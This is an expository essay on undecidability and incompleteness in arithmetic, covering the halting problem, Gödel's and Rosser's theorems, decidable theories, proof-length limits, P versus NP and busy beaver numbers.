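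A program can list the machines that halt by running all of them side by side. If another program could list the machines that never halt, halting would be decidable by Post's theorem. Halting is undecidable, so the set of machines that never halt is not recursively enumerable.

*An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church, 1936) contains a similar, slightly earlier result. Church used a notation for functions in which one computes by rewriting formulas according to fixed rules. If rewriting a formula can lead to one that needs no further rewriting, the latter is the *normal form* of the original. Having a normal form corresponds to halting. Church proved that no method can determine which formulas have one. At Rosser's suggestion, he added that the formulas without one cannot be effectively listed. Those with one can be, so if both lists existed, one could search them for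 any given formula until it appeared. Paul Bernays objected that this reasoning assumes the formula is on one list or the other, which not every mathematician accepts without a way of finding out which. Church answered with a revised proof that takes any list of formulas without a normal form and constructs another such formula that is not on the list.

Church also noticed that nobody can prove that a particular formula's case is impossible to settle. The same holds for machines. If M halts, we could find this out by running it. So a proof that nobody could ever find out whether M halts would show that M does not halt, which would settle the case. Undecidability means that no single program can correctly determine, for every machine, whether it halts.

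### Turning "M halts" into a sentence of arithmetic

To carry this result over to PA, we need, for each machine M, a sentence h_M that PA proves exactly when M halts. This sentence has to use only 0, S, +, × and the logical symbols to express a fact about a machine.

Three numbers completely describe a machine's situation at any point in a run. The number q is the state. The numbers r and l describe the tape in binary, with 1 for a stroke and 0 for a blank. The last digit of r is the cell under the head, the digit before it is the next cell to the right, and so on. The last digit of l is the cell just left of the head, the digit before it is the next cell to the left, and so on. Here is the whole run of the machine that tests whether a number is even or odd, started on two strokes.

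| After step | q | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The machine stops in state 2.

Each line of a machine's table becomes a few equations between the old numbers q, l, r and the new ones q′, l′, r′. This machine has four lines:

- q = 0, r = 2r′ + 1, q′ = 1, l′ = 2l
- q = 1, r = 2r′ + 1, q′ = 0, l′ = 2l
- q = 0, r = 2r′, q′ = 2, l′ = 2l + 1
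- q = 1, r = 2r′, q′ = 0, l′ = 2l + 1

The equation r = 2r′ + 1 means that the head is reading a stroke and that this cell leaves the right-hand side as the head moves on. The equation l′ = 2l means that a blank is added to the left-hand side, and l′ = 2l + 1 means that a stroke is added there. Machines that move left need similar equations with the two sides of the tape exchanged.

A run may have any number of steps, but h_M has a fixed length, so it must use just a few numbers to refer to a whole list. Codes made from powers of primes would work, but PA has no symbol for powers. Gödel used remainders instead. For any finite list of numbers, there are two numbers c and d such that dividing c by 1 + d, 1 + 2d, 1 + 3d and so on gives the list as remainders.

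With d = 6, the first four divisors are 7, 13, 19 and 25. Dividing 35,777 by them leaves remainders 0, 1, 0 and 2, the column of states in the table. Dividing 32,851 leaves 0, 0, 0 and 1, the column for l. Dividing 31,825 leaves 3, 1, 0 and 0, the column for r. The numbers 6, 35,777, 32,851 and 31,825, together with the number of steps, 3, therefore record the entire run.

The sentence for this machine and this input means the following. There is a number x, and there are numbers n, d, a, b and c no greater than x, such that:

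- the remainders in place 0 of the lists for a, b and c are 0, 0 and 3;
- for every i less than n, the remainders in places i and i + 1 satisfy one of the four lines of equations;
- in place n, the state is 2.

For a machine started on a blank tape, the three starting values are all 0. All of these conditions can be written using addition and multiplication. For example, "v is the remainder when c is divided by m" means that v is less than m and that c = u × m + v for some u no greater than c. Every quantifier after the opening "there is a number x" has an upper limit, so h_M is a Σ1 sentence. A program can write out h_M from the machine's table, whether or not the machine halts. Trinity College Dublin's *Gödel, Tarski, Church* instead uses one formula for all machines, with the machine's code number as an extra input.

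### If M halts, PA proves it

If M halts, then particular numbers record its run, and we can prove in PA that M halts just by checking them, however large they are and however we found them.

P3 to P6 let us calculate any sum or product, as in the eleven-line proof that one and one make two, so PA proves every true equation between particular numbers. It refutes every false one in the same way that it refutes S0 + S0 = S0.

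A limited "for all", such as "every y up to 3 has property φ", can be checked case by case, because PA proves that any number up to 3 is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The proof starts from the definition of "y is at most 3", which is "z + y = SSS0 for some z". PA proves, with one instance of induction, that every number is 0 or a successor. If y is the successor of some y′, then P4 and P2 give z + y′ = SS0, which is the same problem with a smaller bound. After three rounds the bound is 0, and the only number at most 0 is 0. A limited "there is" can also be checked case by case, and "and", "or" and "not" need only ordinary logic. So PA proves every true sentence in which all quantifiers have upper limits, and refutes every false one.

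The last step derives ∃x φ(x) from φ(k), where k is a particular number. Suppose PA proves φ(k). By L4, PA also proves ∀x ¬φ(x) → ¬φ(k). Since φ(k) is a theorem, ¬∀x ¬φ(x) follows, and ∃x φ(x) abbreviates this formula. Therefore **PA proves every true Σ1 sentence**, including h_M whenever M halts.

These proofs can be extremely long, but the theorem requires only that they exist. PA proves in this way that x² = 61y² + 1 has a positive solution, and the numeral for x alone, written with S and 0, has 1,766,319,050 symbols. Because the method uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, one can extend the result to pure logic, as Church did.

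### If PA proves it, M halts

The converse needs a different argument, because a proof of ∃x φ(x) may derive a contradiction from the assumption that no such x exists, without producing a number. As Trinity College Dublin warns, even if PA proves that some x records a halting run, we cannot simply assume that x is one of 0, S0, SS0 and so on.

PA cannot prove h_M if M never halts, because PA is Σ1-sound. If PA proves h_M, there really are natural numbers n, d, a, b and c as described. Their remainders encode a run of M that starts correctly, follows M's table at each step and ends after n steps, so M halts.

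Together, the two directions show that PA proves h_M exactly when M halts. Suppose a program could decide provability in PA. Given any machine M, we could write out h_M and use the program to check whether PA proves it. That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so provability in PA is undecidable. Since the theorems of PA are r.e., Post's theorem implies that the sentences PA does not prove are not r.e., which means that no program can list them.

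Hamkins and Nenu describe Turing's own argument in these terms, with "M prints 0" in place of "M halts". Turing applied it to pure logic to answer a question of Hilbert and Ackermann.

The result also has a short direct proof. Salehi (2012), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Phenomenon*, gives one for a small theory of his own by combining the diagonal argument with the translation, and the same reasoning works for PA. Suppose a program could list the sentences that PA does not prove. We could then write a program e that takes a program n as input, searches the list for the sentence "n halts on input n", and halts if it finds that sentence. So e halts on n exactly when PA does not prove that n halts on n. If we run e on its own text, it halts exactly when PA does not prove that it halts. But PA proves that a program halts if the program does halt, and only then. So e halts on its own text exactly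 when it does not, which is a contradiction.

### What the proof assumes

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. If PA were inconsistent, a program could decide provability by checking whether the given text is a sentence and answering "yes" if it is. There would be no unprovable sentences, so a program that prints nothing would list them correctly. The proof above would fail at the step from "PA proves h_M" to "M halts", because PA would prove h_M even for machines that never halt.

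That step is the only place where the proof uses Σ1-soundness, and consistency alone does not justify it. One example is Salehi's small theory, whose language has 0, successor, "less than" and a symbol τ, where τ(e, x, t) means that program e halts on input x by time t. Its axioms are six statements about order, plus every true sentence of the form τ(e, x, t) for particular numbers. A program can check whether any such sentence is true by running e on x until time t. The theory proves "e halts on x" exactly when e halts on x, so the theory is undecidable.

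We can now add the axiom that τ(x, y, z) holds for all x, y and z, which means that every program halts on every input immediately. This axiom is false, but it does not lead to a contradiction, because the theory does not imply that any program is still running at any time. Salehi points out that the enlarged theory is decidable. Since τ always holds, only the theory of 0, successor and order remains, which a program can decide. So a consistent theory that proves all the true halting statements can still be decidable if it also proves false ones.

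PA cannot fail in exactly this way, because it disproves false calculations as well as proving true ones. This allows a subtler proof that assumes only that PA is consistent.

Church's 1936 paper assumed ω-consistency, a condition from Gödel that is stronger than Σ1-soundness. A theory is *ω-consistent* if it never proves that some number has a property while also refuting the property for each particular number 0, 1, 2, and so on. Suppose a theory contains the axioms of PA and proves a false Σ1 sentence ∃x φ(x). Since the sentence is false, φ(k) is false for each k, and the theory refutes each φ(k) by calculation, so it is not ω-consistent. An ω-consistent theory that contains PA is therefore Σ1-sound, and the proof applies to it.

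The theory must also be strong enough to prove h_M whenever M halts. The theory of 0, successor and order is sound, since it is true of the natural numbers, but it has no addition, multiplication or τ and cannot express in general that a program halts. If it could, its decision procedure would solve the halting problem.

The proof that no program can list the unprovable sentences also works for theories without a proof checker. The theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic proves h_M exactly when M halts, so Salehi's argument applies and no program can list the sentences it does not prove, which are the false ones. But no program can list this theory's theorems either. If one did, we could turn its list of truths into a list of falsehoods by picking out the sentences that begin with ¬ and removing that symbol. The theorems of PA are r.e. because a program can check PA's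 proofs, and this accounts for the difference between provable and unprovable sentences.

PA proves that many machines never halt. For example, Tennenbaum's argument can be carried out in PA to show that a machine searching for positive solutions of x² = 2y² never halts. But PA cannot prove this for every machine that never halts. If it could, a program could run the enumerator and pick out the theorems of the form ¬h_M, which would list exactly the machines that never halt, and no program can do that. So there is at least one machine M that never halts although PA does not prove ¬h_M. PA does not prove h_M either, since h_M is false. Therefore h_M is independent of PA, and ¬h_M is a true statement that one could add to the axioms.

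## Would better axioms let a program decide provability?

Adding the true sentence ¬h_M to PA settles the case of one machine, and we could try adding more axioms to settle the rest. Turing explained in 1936 that if a consistent system proved either U or its negation for every formula U, a machine could decide provability. To find out whether a particular U is provable, we would run K, his machine that proves all the provable formulas one after another. Turing wrote that "sooner or later K will reach either U or –U." If K reaches U, then U is provable. If it reaches the negation, then U is not provable, because the system is consistent.

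A theory is *complete* if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Turing's remark is a case of Post's theorem and applies to any complete, consistent theory whose theorems a program can list. In such a theory, the unprovable sentences are exactly those with provable negations. A program can therefore list them too, by removing the ¬ from each theorem that begins with it. Since both lists exist, provability is decidable.

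### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

We can also use the remark to prove incompleteness. A program can list the theorems of PA, but no program can decide provability in PA, so PA is not complete. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) puts this proof among "the computer scientist's proofs" of incompleteness and suggests it for a first course. The proof works for any Σ1-sound theory that includes PA and has axioms a program can list. Such a theory proves h_M exactly when M halts, so it is undecidable and therefore incomplete. This is a version of the first incompleteness theorem, which Gödel published in 1931, five years before Turing described his machines.

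Gödel's own proof constructs a specific independent sentence. He worked in a system called P, related to Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, but the same steps work in PA (Cheng 2020, *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

Take any formula with one free variable, and let n be its code. The *self-application* of n is the sentence you get by replacing the variable with the numeral for n. For example, if n is the code of "x is even", the self-application of n means that n is even. A program can compute self-applications, so there is a formula D(x) of arithmetic meaning "no number codes a PA proof of the self-application of x". Let d be the code of D(x), and let G be the sentence D(d). Then G is the self-application of d, so G is true exactly when PA does not prove G. PA can also prove this equivalence, because it can carry out the calculation that turns d into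 the code of G.

Suppose PA proves G. Then some number codes the proof, so "PA proves G" is a true Σ1 sentence, and PA proves it. By the equivalence, PA also proves ¬G, so PA is inconsistent.

Suppose instead that PA proves ¬G. Then PA proves the Σ1 sentence "some number codes a proof of G". If PA is consistent, it does not also prove G, so this Σ1 sentence is false and PA is not Σ1-sound. Gödel assumed ω-consistency, which rules this out. So G is independent of PA, and it is true because PA does not prove it.

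G is a statement about numbers, and its construction guarantees only that G and "PA does not prove G" are both true or both false. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the theorems advises caution about describing G as a sentence that states its own unprovability, as popular accounts often do.

Turing distinguished his result from Gödel's. Gödel had found sentences that a system neither proves nor refutes, while Turing had shown that no method can determine which formulas are provable. Turing remarked that an undecidable formal system must be incomplete. The converse is false, since some incomplete theories are decidable.

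### The second incompleteness theorem

Con(PA) is the sentence "no number codes a PA proof of 0 = S0". Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove Con(PA).

The sketch starts from the first half of the argument about G, which assumes only that PA is consistent and shows that PA then does not prove G, so G is true. Every step of that argument concerns finite texts and calculations with their codes, and PA can carry out these steps using induction. PA therefore proves the sentence Con(PA) → G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G by modus ponens, but a consistent PA does not prove G.

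The hard part is to show that PA can carry out the argument. In particular, PA has to prove that whenever a number codes a proof of a sentence, another number codes a proof that the sentence is provable. Cheng recounts that Gödel only sketched the proof of the second theorem and promised a full version that he never published. The first detailed proof appeared in a 1939 book by Hilbert and Bernays.

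PA is consistent because its axioms are true, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt its consistency. ZF can formalise this argument, but PA cannot, because no formula in PA's language defines the set of codes of the true sentences of that language, as Alfred Tarski proved.

### Which theories can a program decide?

Turing's remark rules out one combination, a complete theory whose theorems a program can list but not decide. Other combinations do occur.

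| Theory | Complete | Decidable | Theorems r.e. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers with addition only | yes | yes | yes |
| Real numbers with addition and multiplication | yes | yes | yes |
| Logic with no symbol except equality | no | yes | yes |
| PA | no | no | yes |
| All truths of arithmetic | yes | no | no |

Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, presented the result about addition at a conference in 1929. Stansifer (1984), in *Presburger's Article on Integer Arithmetic*, translates the paper. Presburger's theory covers the negative whole numbers as well, and his method removes quantifiers one at a time until only a calculation remains. Take this sentence:

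∀y ∃x (x + x + x = y or x + x + x + 1 = y).

There is an x with x + x + x = y exactly when y leaves remainder 0 on division by 3, and an x with x + x + x + 1 = y exactly when y leaves remainder 1. So the sentence means that every y leaves remainder 0 or 1. Only the remainder matters, so we only need to test y = 0, 1 and 2. The sentence fails for 2, so it is false and the theory refutes it. In general, the method replaces "there is an x" with equations and conditions on remainders for the other variables. Each replacement follows from the axioms, so the theory proves or refutes every sentence.

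Presburger never received a doctorate for this. Stansifer reports that Tarski, whose lectures had prompted the work, apparently thought it was an obvious use of an older technique. Martin Davis programmed the method in 1954 on a computer with 1,024 words of memory. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any decision method for this theory must take at least about 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of length n, where c is a positive constant.

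Halting causes no trouble here because the theory cannot express it. The sentence h_M records a run by remainders, and this requires multiplying variables together. Multiplication without addition is decidable too, as Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930. But Julia Robinson, in *Definability and Decision Problems in Arithmetic*, showed that multiplication and the successor operation together are enough to define addition. For positive whole numbers, a + b = c holds exactly when

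(ac + 1)(bc + 1) = c²(ab + 1) + 1.

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling leaves (a + b)c = c². The original equation uses only multiplication and "the next number after", so a program that could decide the sentences built from these two operations could also decide the sentences with addition.

For the real numbers, by contrast, Tarski showed that a program can decide every sentence that uses addition, multiplication and order, again by removing quantifiers. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c. The answers don't always hold for whole numbers, since x² = 2y² has a positive real solution for every positive y but no positive solutions in whole numbers. The method can't be restricted to whole numbers either, because no formula in this language is true of exactly the whole numbers. If there were one, a program could use it to translate every sentence of arithmetic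 into a sentence about the reals and decide it.

The logic of equality alone, which has only logical axioms and no symbols for numbers or operations, is incomplete. It neither proves nor refutes the sentence "there are two different objects", because that sentence is false in a world with one object and true in a world with two.

A program can still decide provability when sentences can only say whether objects are equal. Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, shows that every sentence true in all worlds is provable in logic. To test a sentence with q quantifiers, we only have to check worlds with 1, 2, …, q objects. Evaluating the sentence involves choosing at most q objects, one after another, and the result depends only on which choices are equal. A world with q objects has enough for every choice to be different, so larger worlds give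 the same result.

A program can also extend any consistent, decidable theory to one that is consistent, decidable and complete. It goes through all sentences in order and adds each one that is consistent with the theory and the earlier additions. If those additions are B₁, …, Bₖ, the program skips A exactly when the theory proves (B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₖ) → ¬A, which it can check because the theory is decidable. For example, if the program starts with the logic of equality and the first sentence is "there is exactly one object", it produces the theory of a world with one object. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) credits the general result to Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson, who published *Undecidable Theories* in 1953. A theory has a consistent, decidable extension exactly when it has a consistent, complete one whose theorems a program can list.

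The truths of arithmetic form a complete theory, because for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. But no program can list these truths, so if we took them all as axioms, no program could check proofs from them.

### Adding axioms to PA

If we add true axioms to PA that a program can list, the new theory is still Σ1-sound, so it is undecidable and incomplete for the same reasons as PA. For example, PA + Con(PA) proves more than PA, but by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency. We can add its consistency statement as a further axiom, and so on, without ever reaching a complete theory.

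False axioms need a different argument. Salehi's small theory of halting became decidable when we added a false axiom, and PA also has consistent extensions with false axioms, such as PA + ¬Con(PA). If this theory were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA), which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem. Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, calls it a "self-hating theory" because it is consistent but proves that PA, and therefore the theory itself, is inconsistent. It also proves that a machine searching for a contradiction in PA eventually halts, although the machine actually runs forever. So we can no longer determine whether M halts by asking whether the theory proves h_M.

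To handle such theories, we use a problem that is easier than the halting problem but still impossible to solve. A program run on its own text may halt with output 1, halt with output 0, halt with some other output, or run forever. The problem is to write a *separator*, a program that always halts, accepts every program that outputs 1 on its own text, and rejects every program that outputs 0. It may accept or reject the others.

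Suppose there is such a separator. We can then write a program q that does the following:

    on input p:
        run the separator on p
        if it accepts, output 0
        if it rejects, output 1

Since the separator always halts, q does too. If the separator accepts q, then q outputs 0 on its own text, so the separator should have rejected it. If the separator rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the separator should have accepted it. So no separator exists. Logicians call the programs with output 1 and the programs with output 0 *inseparable*. Aaronson uses a version with blank tapes, which he calls the Consistent Guessing Problem, and notes that Kleene's 1967 textbook contains essentially the same argument.

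The next step is to write, for each program p, a sentence s_p that PA proves if p outputs 1 on its own text and refutes if p outputs 0. The obvious choice is "some number records a run of p that outputs 1", but a small addition makes the proof easier:

*Some x records a run of p with output 1, and no number up to x records a run of p with output 0.*

If p outputs 1, s_p is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. If p outputs 0, some number k records that run. PA proves that every x is either at most k or at least k. For x at most k, PA proves case by case that none of 0, 1, …, k records a run with output 1. For x at least k, k is a number up to x that records a run with output 0. So PA proves that no x meets both conditions, which refutes s_p.

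Let T be any consistent theory in the language of PA that contains PA, even one with false axioms. T still proves s_p for every p that outputs 1 and refutes s_p for every p that outputs 0. Since T is consistent, it does not prove any s_p that it refutes. If T were decidable, a program that accepts p when T proves s_p and rejects p otherwise would be a separator. So **every consistent extension of PA is undecidable**. By Turing's remark, every consistent extension whose axioms a program can list is also incomplete.

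Rosser (1936) introduced the idea of comparing two searches to see which succeeds first, in *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church*. Gödel and Church had assumed ω-consistency, and Rosser proved that consistency is enough to show both that an independent sentence exists and that no decision method does. Aaronson describes Rosser's sentence as equivalent to the claim that every proof of it has a shorter disproof. If a consistent theory proved or refuted this sentence, one could search the finitely many texts up to the length of that proof or refutation and find a contradiction either way.

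According to *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020), Kleene connected Rosser's theorem with inseparable sets in 1950, and Andrey Kolmogorov explained the connection to his student Uspensky on 2 December 1952. The connection implies that PA's provable and refutable sentences are themselves inseparable. No program can sort the sentences of arithmetic into two boxes, with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other, even if independent sentences can go in either. Sorting the sentences s_p with such a program would give a separator.

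Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson called a theory *essentially undecidable* if all its consistent extensions in the same language are undecidable. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) notes that a theory is essentially undecidable if no program can separate its provable sentences from its refutable ones. The converse is false, since in 1961 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht found an essentially undecidable theory for which a program can separate them.

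### Robinson's arithmetic Q

If stronger axioms do not help, perhaps weaker ones do. The theory Q, which Raphael Robinson introduced, drops induction entirely. It has only seven axioms, P1 to P6 and one more:

∀x (¬(x = 0) → ∃y (x = Sy)).

This means that every number except 0 is a successor. Cheng's 2020 survey points out that Q cannot prove that (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z). It also cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x. All seven axioms hold in a structure that contains the natural numbers and two extra objects a and b, each its own successor, with 0 + a = b and 0 + b = a, if we define the other sums and products suitably.

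Q still proves everything the last argument needed. Its axioms for addition and multiplication give the result of every calculation with particular numbers. PA used induction to show that every number is 0 or a successor, but Q has this as an axiom. For a particular k, a proof in Q that every x is at most k or at least k can remove one S at a time from x and k until one of them is 0. So Q proves s_p when p outputs 1 and refutes it when p outputs 0, which makes Q essentially undecidable. PA, ZFC's theorems about arithmetic and every other consistent theory in this language that contains Q are also essentially undecidable.

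Because Q has finitely many axioms, the result extends to theories weaker than Q. Let q be the sentence that joins Q's seven axioms with "and", and let T be any theory in the language of arithmetic that is consistent with Q, even if it proves none of Q's axioms. T together with q proves a sentence A exactly when T alone proves q → A, so if T were decidable, T together with q would be decidable too. But T together with q is a consistent extension of Q and therefore undecidable, so T is undecidable as well.

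Cheng (2023) notes in *On the Relationships Between Some Meta-Mathematical Properties of Arithmetical Theories* that Q stops being essentially undecidable if we delete any one of its axioms. Suppose we delete P1, which states that 0 is not a successor. The other six axioms all hold in a world whose only number is 0, with S0 = 0, 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 × 0 = 0. If we add the axiom "0 is the only number", which is false of the natural numbers, a program can decide the resulting theory by evaluating each sentence in that world. Without that addition, the six axioms are still undecidable because they are consistent with Q, and the same is true of any theory we get by deleting axioms from Q.

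### Hilbert's decision problem

Deleting all seven axioms leaves pure first-order logic. In 1928 Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a method that determines whether any given formula of pure logic is valid, meaning true in every world. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a formula is valid exactly when it is provable, so such a method would also decide provability. The problem of finding one is called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem".

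If T has no axioms of its own, the previous argument shows that provability in pure logic is undecidable. Let q be the conjunction of Q's axioms. Q proves a sentence A exactly when pure logic proves q → A, so a method for deciding provability in pure logic would also decide provability in Q, which is impossible. This argument would not work directly with PA, because PA has infinitely many axioms, which cannot be joined into a single sentence.

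Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson found this proof, but Church had answered the question shortly before Turing, in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He began with a small system of arithmetic whose axioms are mainly the finitely many equations needed to compute certain functions. Pure logic has no special symbols for numbers, so Church replaced each function with a relation. For example, he replaced the symbol for "the successor of y" with a relation that holds between x and y when x is the successor of y. He then replaced these relations with variables that can stand for any relation, and joined the axioms into one formula U. A sentence is provable in the arithmetical system exactly when pure logic proves U → R, where R is the translation of the sentence.

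A program can list all the provable formulas of pure logic, as Turing's machine K does. Church's theorem and Post's theorem together imply that no program can list the unprovable ones. A program can list the unprovable formulas of the logic of equality, because its only relation symbol is equality.

Church added that the decision problem remains unsolvable even for formulas that begin with three "there is" quantifiers, followed by any number of "for all" quantifiers, and contain no others.

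## How long must a search run before its failure shows anything?

Suppose a program has checked every text of up to a million symbols and found no PA proof of some sentence. We then know only that any proof of it is longer than a million symbols. To conclude that there is no proof, we would need a limit on how long the sentence's shortest proof could be, and no program can compute such a limit for every sentence.

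### A limit on length would decide provability

Suppose f were a computable function such that every theorem of PA with m symbols had a proof with at most f(m) symbols. We could then test any sentence with m symbols by computing f(m) and running the checker on every text of up to f(m) symbols. If none of them proved the sentence, it would have no proof. This procedure would decide provability in PA, which is impossible, so there is no such f. The same holds for ZF, the axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. Kirst and Hermes (2021), in *Synthetic Undecidability and Incompleteness of First-Order Axiom Systems in Coq*, verified the undecidability of both theories with Coq, a proof assistant.

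For each sentence length, there is a limit on how long a search must run before its failure shows that a sentence has no proof. There are only finitely many sentences with m symbols, and each one that is a theorem has a shortest proof. Let L(m) be the length of the longest of these shortest proofs. The only sentence with three symbols is 0 = 0, which is its own one-line proof, so L(3) = 3. L(m) is a definite number for every m, but no program computes L or any function that is always at least as large.

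For example, 2ᵐ is computable, so for some m there is a theorem with m symbols whose shortest proof has more than 2ᵐ symbols. The same is true of a tower of exponents m storeys high. Each such limit fails for infinitely many theorems. If it failed for only finitely many, we could raise it at those lengths and get a computable limit that always held.

### Stronger axioms can shorten proofs

Gödel announced in 1936 that a stronger system proves new sentences and also shortens the proofs of some old ones by more than any computable factor. He compared systems of arithmetic in which each can refer to sets that the one before it cannot, and he measured the length of a proof in lines. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a short argument in 1971 that works for theories like PA when length is measured in symbols.

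Let C be the sentence Con(PA), and compare PA with PA + C. For every sentence X, C → (¬C → X) is a theorem of logic, so PA + C proves ¬C → X with one use of modus ponens. Let k be the number of symbols in this proof.

Suppose there were a computable function f such that, whenever PA + C proves a theorem of PA in k symbols, PA alone proves it in at most f(k) symbols. We could then find out whether PA proves ¬C → X by checking all texts of up to f(k) symbols. But PA proves ¬C → X exactly when PA + ¬C proves X, so we could decide provability in PA + ¬C. PA + ¬C is a consistent extension of PA, and every such extension is undecidable, so no such f exists.

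A particular program makes the effect easier to see. Let M do the following:

    for each text of at most 10^100 symbols
        if it is a PA proof that M halts, loop forever
    stop

M can refer to itself by the same kind of substitution that produces Gödel's sentence G. Suppose there is a PA proof, within the limit, that M halts. Then M finds it and loops forever, and PA can prove this by computing M's run up to the loop. PA would therefore prove both that M halts and that it doesn't. So if PA is consistent, M finds no such proof and halts.

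PA proves that M halts, because it proves every true Σ1 sentence, but the proof has more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The argument in the last paragraph is a far shorter proof in PA + Con(PA). A reader's comment on Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* mentions similar machines for ZFC, which are easy to prove halting with Con(ZFC) but have only unimaginably long halting proofs in ZFC itself.

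### Is there a proof with at most n symbols?

Whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is decidable, because a program can check every text up to that length. But each extra symbol allowed multiplies the work by about sixteen, which raises the question of whether there is a faster method.

Gödel considered this question in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the letter's main point in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026): if a machine needed only about n or n² steps to find a proof of length n, it could do all of mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Gödel reasoned that one could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. He accepted that a failed search would not rule out longer proofs, but thought this would hardly matter to a working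 mathematician.

He also stated in the letter that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n, which Samuel Buss proved for first-order logic in 1995. Nobody has closed the huge gap between that lower limit and the roughly 16ⁿ steps of the exhaustive search, because the question of how many steps are needed is a form of P versus NP.

*P* is the class of problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. *NP* is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For the n-symbol question, the certificate is the proof. Whether a program can check the proof in polynomial time depends on how we write n. In decimal, the limit 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits, and a proof within that limit may be far too long to check in polynomial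 time. We write n in unary, as a row of n strokes, so that the input is at least as long as any proof within the limit.

In this form the question is *NP-complete*. It belongs to NP, and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. To show that they all translate into it, it is enough to translate one known NP-complete problem into it in polynomial time. The standard choice is satisfiability, which asks whether the letters in a formula made from p, q, … with "and", "or" and "not" can each be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. *The Cook-Levin theorem* (Balbach 2025) gives a formally verified proof that satisfiability is NP-complete.

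To translate a formula, we replace p with x = 0, q with y = 0 and so on, and put "there is" in front for each variable. For example, "(p or q) and (not p or not q)" becomes

∃x∃y ((x = 0 or y = 0) and (¬(x = 0) or ¬(y = 0))).

Making p true and q false satisfies the formula, so PA can prove the sentence by taking 0 for x and S0 for y. Such a proof goes through the formula piece by piece, so its length is at most a fixed power of the formula's length. We use that bound as n. If no choice satisfies the formula, the sentence is false and PA has no proof of it of any length. A fast method for deciding whether PA proves a sentence in at most n symbols would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability.

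Even when the search is limited to proofs of at most n symbols, a "yes" has a short certificate, the proof itself, but nobody knows how to give a short certificate for a "no". If every such "no" had one, so would every "no" for every problem in NP, which most specialists doubt.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to that day's entry in Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns the *permanent* of an n × n table of numbers, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. The determinant needs only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is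 a positive constant, and that OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any power of n but more slowly than an exponential. Many researchers saw this as a necessary step before proving P ≠ NP, but it does not settle the n-symbol question.

If P equaled NP, a program could, at least in theory, search for proofs of a million symbols in a reasonable number of steps. It still could not decide provability in PA, because no program can compute, for each statement, the proof length at which the search can safely stop.

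### Busy beaver numbers

We can find out how long a search needs to run by treating it as a Turing machine and asking how long machines of a given size can run before they halt. In 1962 Tibor Radó turned this question into what he called the busy beaver game. The *busy beaver number* BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine takes if it starts on a blank tape and eventually halts, including the step on which it halts.

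Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, describes a two-state Turing machine. In state A, if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke, moves right and enters B; if it reads a stroke, it moves left and enters B. In state B, if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke, moves left and enters A; if it reads a stroke, it halts. Starting on a blank tape, it writes four strokes and halts on its sixth step. No other two-state machine that halts from a blank tape takes longer, so BB(2) = 6.

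An n-state machine's table has 2n entries, and each entry is either "halt" or one of 4n combinations of symbol, direction and next state, so there are (4n + 1)²ⁿ machines.

| States | Machines | BB(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |

Anyone who knows BB(n) can settle the halting problem for any n-state machine by running it for BB(n) steps. If it has not halted by then, it never will, because no n-state machine that halts takes longer. An upper bound on BB(n) would also work, so no computable function is at least as large as BB(n) for every n.

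BB eventually exceeds every computable function f and stays above it. A machine can write the number n on its tape using about log n states, compute f(n) with a fixed number of states, and then run for more than f(n) further steps before halting. Once n is large, this takes far fewer than n states, and a machine with n states can run for at least as long.

Four tape cells are enough to encode one of our sixteen symbols, so a machine can write a sentence of m symbols on a blank tape with 4m states, then use a fixed number of further states, c, to search for a proof in PA. It halts exactly when the sentence is a theorem. So if it runs for BB(4m + c) steps without halting, the sentence is unprovable. However, no program can compute BB(4m + c) for every m.

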